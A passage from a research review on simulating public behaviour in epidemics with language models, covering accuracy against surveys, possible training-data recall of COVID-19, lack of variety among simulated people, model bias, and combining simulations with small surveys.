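| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20% | 56% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33% | 46% | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini | 28% | 47% | 53% |

Between 2018 and 2019 the survey rate fell by 15 points, but none of the simulated rates fell. A forecast that repeated the previous autumn's figure would have been off by 12 points in 2018 and 15 in 2019. Three of the four models came closer than that in 2018, but only Claude did in 2019. The models also had an advantage over a forecaster, because their examples came from the same survey round they were meant to reproduce. The comparison between years is rough because the team formed new groups for each round.

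The models also reproduced the relationships between answers less accurately than the answers to single questions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with real answers, they scored around 0.8 for the spread of answers to single questions, but mostly between 0.5 and 0.7 for how pairs of answers go together. A simulation could therefore get the number of refusers right but their ages or beliefs wrong. Marciaga and colleagues conclude that simulated answers should not replace human surveys without better methods and more validation.

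Other studies have found models too willing to accept vaccines. *Evaluating the Bias in LLMs for Surveying Opinion and Decision Making* (2025) compared simulated answers with a survey of Americans and found that some models predicted that everyone would accept a vaccine. *Can A Society of Generative Agents Simulate Human Behavior* (2025) tested several models in a simulated town of 100 people and argued that some leaned towards acceptance because of their training data. Companies also train chat models to give responsible advice, so the models may answer with what a person should do. Real surveys, such as the Facebook survey of vaccine uptake, have the same kind of error. Adding more respondents of the same kind doesn't correct it in real or simulated surveys.

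### Do the models already know how the pandemic went?

The most serious objection to these results is that the models' training data includes text written after 2020. A model trained on accounts of the French lockdowns may be reproducing what happened when it appears to predict it. Any test on COVID-19 would then overstate how well the method would work in a new pandemic.

To address this objection, Mao and colleagues removed calendar dates from the prompt in their main test and described the disease only as a respiratory infection with fever. They then repeated the forecasts with less information and with more.

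| What the prompt revealed | Mean score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| No disease name, dates or country, and words such as "high" instead of case numbers | 1,380 |
| No disease name or dates (main test) | 1,298 |
| COVID-19, France and the date of each week | 1,241 |
| Mobility data instead of a language model | 2,443 |

Naming the disease and the week improved GPT-4o mini's score by only 4%, which suggests that the model was not mainly recalling the history of the pandemic. Hiding more information made the score 6% worse. Recall would produce the same order of scores, but the differences are small and could be due to chance with only 13 forecast dates. Even the most heavily disguised version scored far better than the mobility version.

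The test cannot fully rule out that a model recognised the pandemic. The main prompt still included the country's name, 303,116 new cases in a week and 33,509 deaths so far, from which a model could identify the autumn of 2020. Even the most disguised prompt described a country that had been under restrictions for 33 weeks and had just closed all but essential workplaces, which fits few events other than COVID-19.

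A model could also benefit from hindsight about the pandemic without recognising the particular week. Its training data include thousands of accounts of how people behave in a lockdown, which no model had been trained on in early 2020. The researchers had this hindsight too, and put some of it into the prompt, which states that people grow tired of long restrictions and never comply perfectly. Forecasters may fairly use these lessons next time, but they might not apply to a disease that mainly kills children, or one that spreads through water. The French test doesn't measure how well the method would work for such a disease.

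The other two studies did not test for this problem. The Beijing study used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. The survey results appeared in a journal in 2025, so they were probably not in the model's training data, but a great deal about life in Beijing under COVID-19 controls presumably was. Chen and colleagues also used the model to simulate the end of those controls in December 2022, and it projected less avoidance of frozen food but more disinfection of drains. They had no survey from that period to check the result, and the training data may well have covered it too.

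Language models can get a figure wrong even when it was probably in their training data. In the influenza study, the models overstated the vaccination rate, although American health authorities publish these rates every year.

A model trained only on text from before 2020 would not have seen accounts of the pandemic, but the models of that time were far weaker, so a poor result would prove little. Newer models than those in these studies would probably reason better about individual diaries, but their training data also contains more about the pandemic, so testing them on 2020 would not show whether they can stand in for missing data. A better test is to publish forecasts before the outcome is known, for instance for the coming influenza season.

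### Variety, choice of model and bias

Simulated people tend to be too similar to one another. If 60% of office workers with elderly parents would visit them during a lockdown, a model that gives the most likely answer for each worker would have all of them visit. A slightly worse epidemic might reduce the real share to 45%, but the simulated share would drop from 100% to zero.

In *Mimic or Miss*, a poster from the Swiss university EPFL, Wannack, Mohanty and Salathé describe a failure in their first simulation, where agents of every personality type went into quarantine once infections passed 1% of the population. In a refined version, the agents isolated more gradually, their personalities made a difference, and the epidemic had several peaks, as real ones do.

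One remedy is to ask the model for a probability instead of a decision, as the Beijing study did. Another is to give it more detail about each person. GABLE's diaries do this quite well, because a shop worker with 15 contacts and a retired person with two will respond differently to the same rules. However, the team ran the models at a low temperature, which makes answers less random, so two people with identical diaries would usually behave alike.

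More detail helps only up to a point. Marciaga and colleagues cite a study by Park and others that based simulated people on two-hour interviews with 1,052 individuals. The simulations predicted participants' answers to a standard survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced them when they retook it. For example, if participants gave the same answer 80% of the time, the simulations would be right 68% of the time. Marciaga and colleagues also cite a study by Peng and others, covering 164 outcomes, in which the correlation between digital twins and their human originals averaged only about 0.2, and the twins varied less than the humans. A forecast of a national total can still be accurate if errors about individuals cancel out, but not if the simulation misses unusual people, such as the few who keep meeting dozens of others and spread much of the disease.

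The choice of model also changes the result. In the second French lockdown, average daily contacts ranged from 4.0 to 5.8 across GABLE's three language models. To match hospital admissions, the team had to multiply GPT-4o mini's contacts by a median of 1.59 and Gemini's by 1.13. These multipliers also reflect other influences on the spread of the disease, but a gap this large suggests that GPT-4o mini's simulated people were much more cautious than Gemini's. Mao and colleagues propose combining several models in future. That would help with errors that differ between models, but all four models in the influenza study overstated vaccination without survey data, so their average would also be too high.

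Bias between groups is harder to fix. Because the team chooses the profiles, a simulated sample can match the census perfectly on age, income and race. Post-stratification then has nothing to correct, even though the answers within each group may still be wrong. In *Evaluating the Bias in LLMs for Surveying Opinion and Decision Making*, Llama 3 reflected differences by race and income better than other models but also introduced biases absent from the survey. GABLE avoids some of this risk by using only age and the diary, but it therefore has no information about politics. Politics was closely linked to mask-wearing in the United States, so the same design might do worse there than in France.

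### Combining simulations with real posts

GABLE and the Beijing and influenza studies used no social media posts. GABLE used diaries, official rules and epidemic figures, and the other two used surveys. Pirolli and colleagues gave simulated people information from tweets, but simulated them with a model of memory, not a language model. Outside pandemic research, *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* tested whether language models with assigned personas could predict how people react on social media, and found that they could, to a modest extent.

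A small sample of posts could make up for the simulation's lack of information about the present. A team might put a few hundred recent posts from a region into the prompt, so that the simulated people could respond to a rumour or a local protest. But the posts would also bring back the platform's bias.

A small survey would be a better source for correcting the simulated totals. The partial pooling formula can combine the two, with the simulated figure in place of the national one. Suppose a simulation estimates that 45% of people in a region are staying at home, and such simulations typically miss by 10 points. A random survey of 50 residents gives 60%. The survey gets a weight of 50 / (50 + 25), or two-thirds, so the combined estimate is 55%. Its typical error is 5.8 points, compared with 7.1 for the survey alone. The simulation adds about as much information as 25 more interviews, and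 would add as much as 100 if it typically missed by only 5 points.

The 10-point error in this example is realistic. In the influenza study, Claude Sonnet 4 was typically off by about that much across the two groups and three autumns, even when it was given real respondents as examples. The calculation also assumes that a simulation is as likely to be too high as too low. If the simulation usually overstates vaccination, the team has to measure the average error in earlier surveys and subtract it before doing the calculation.

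Posts would count for less than interviews in the same formula, because 50 people who tweet about masks are not a random sample of a region. A team could instead use posts for the people who post and simulations for everyone else. In Canada, only about 5% of people tweeted about health measures, so simulations would have to supply about 95% of the estimate.
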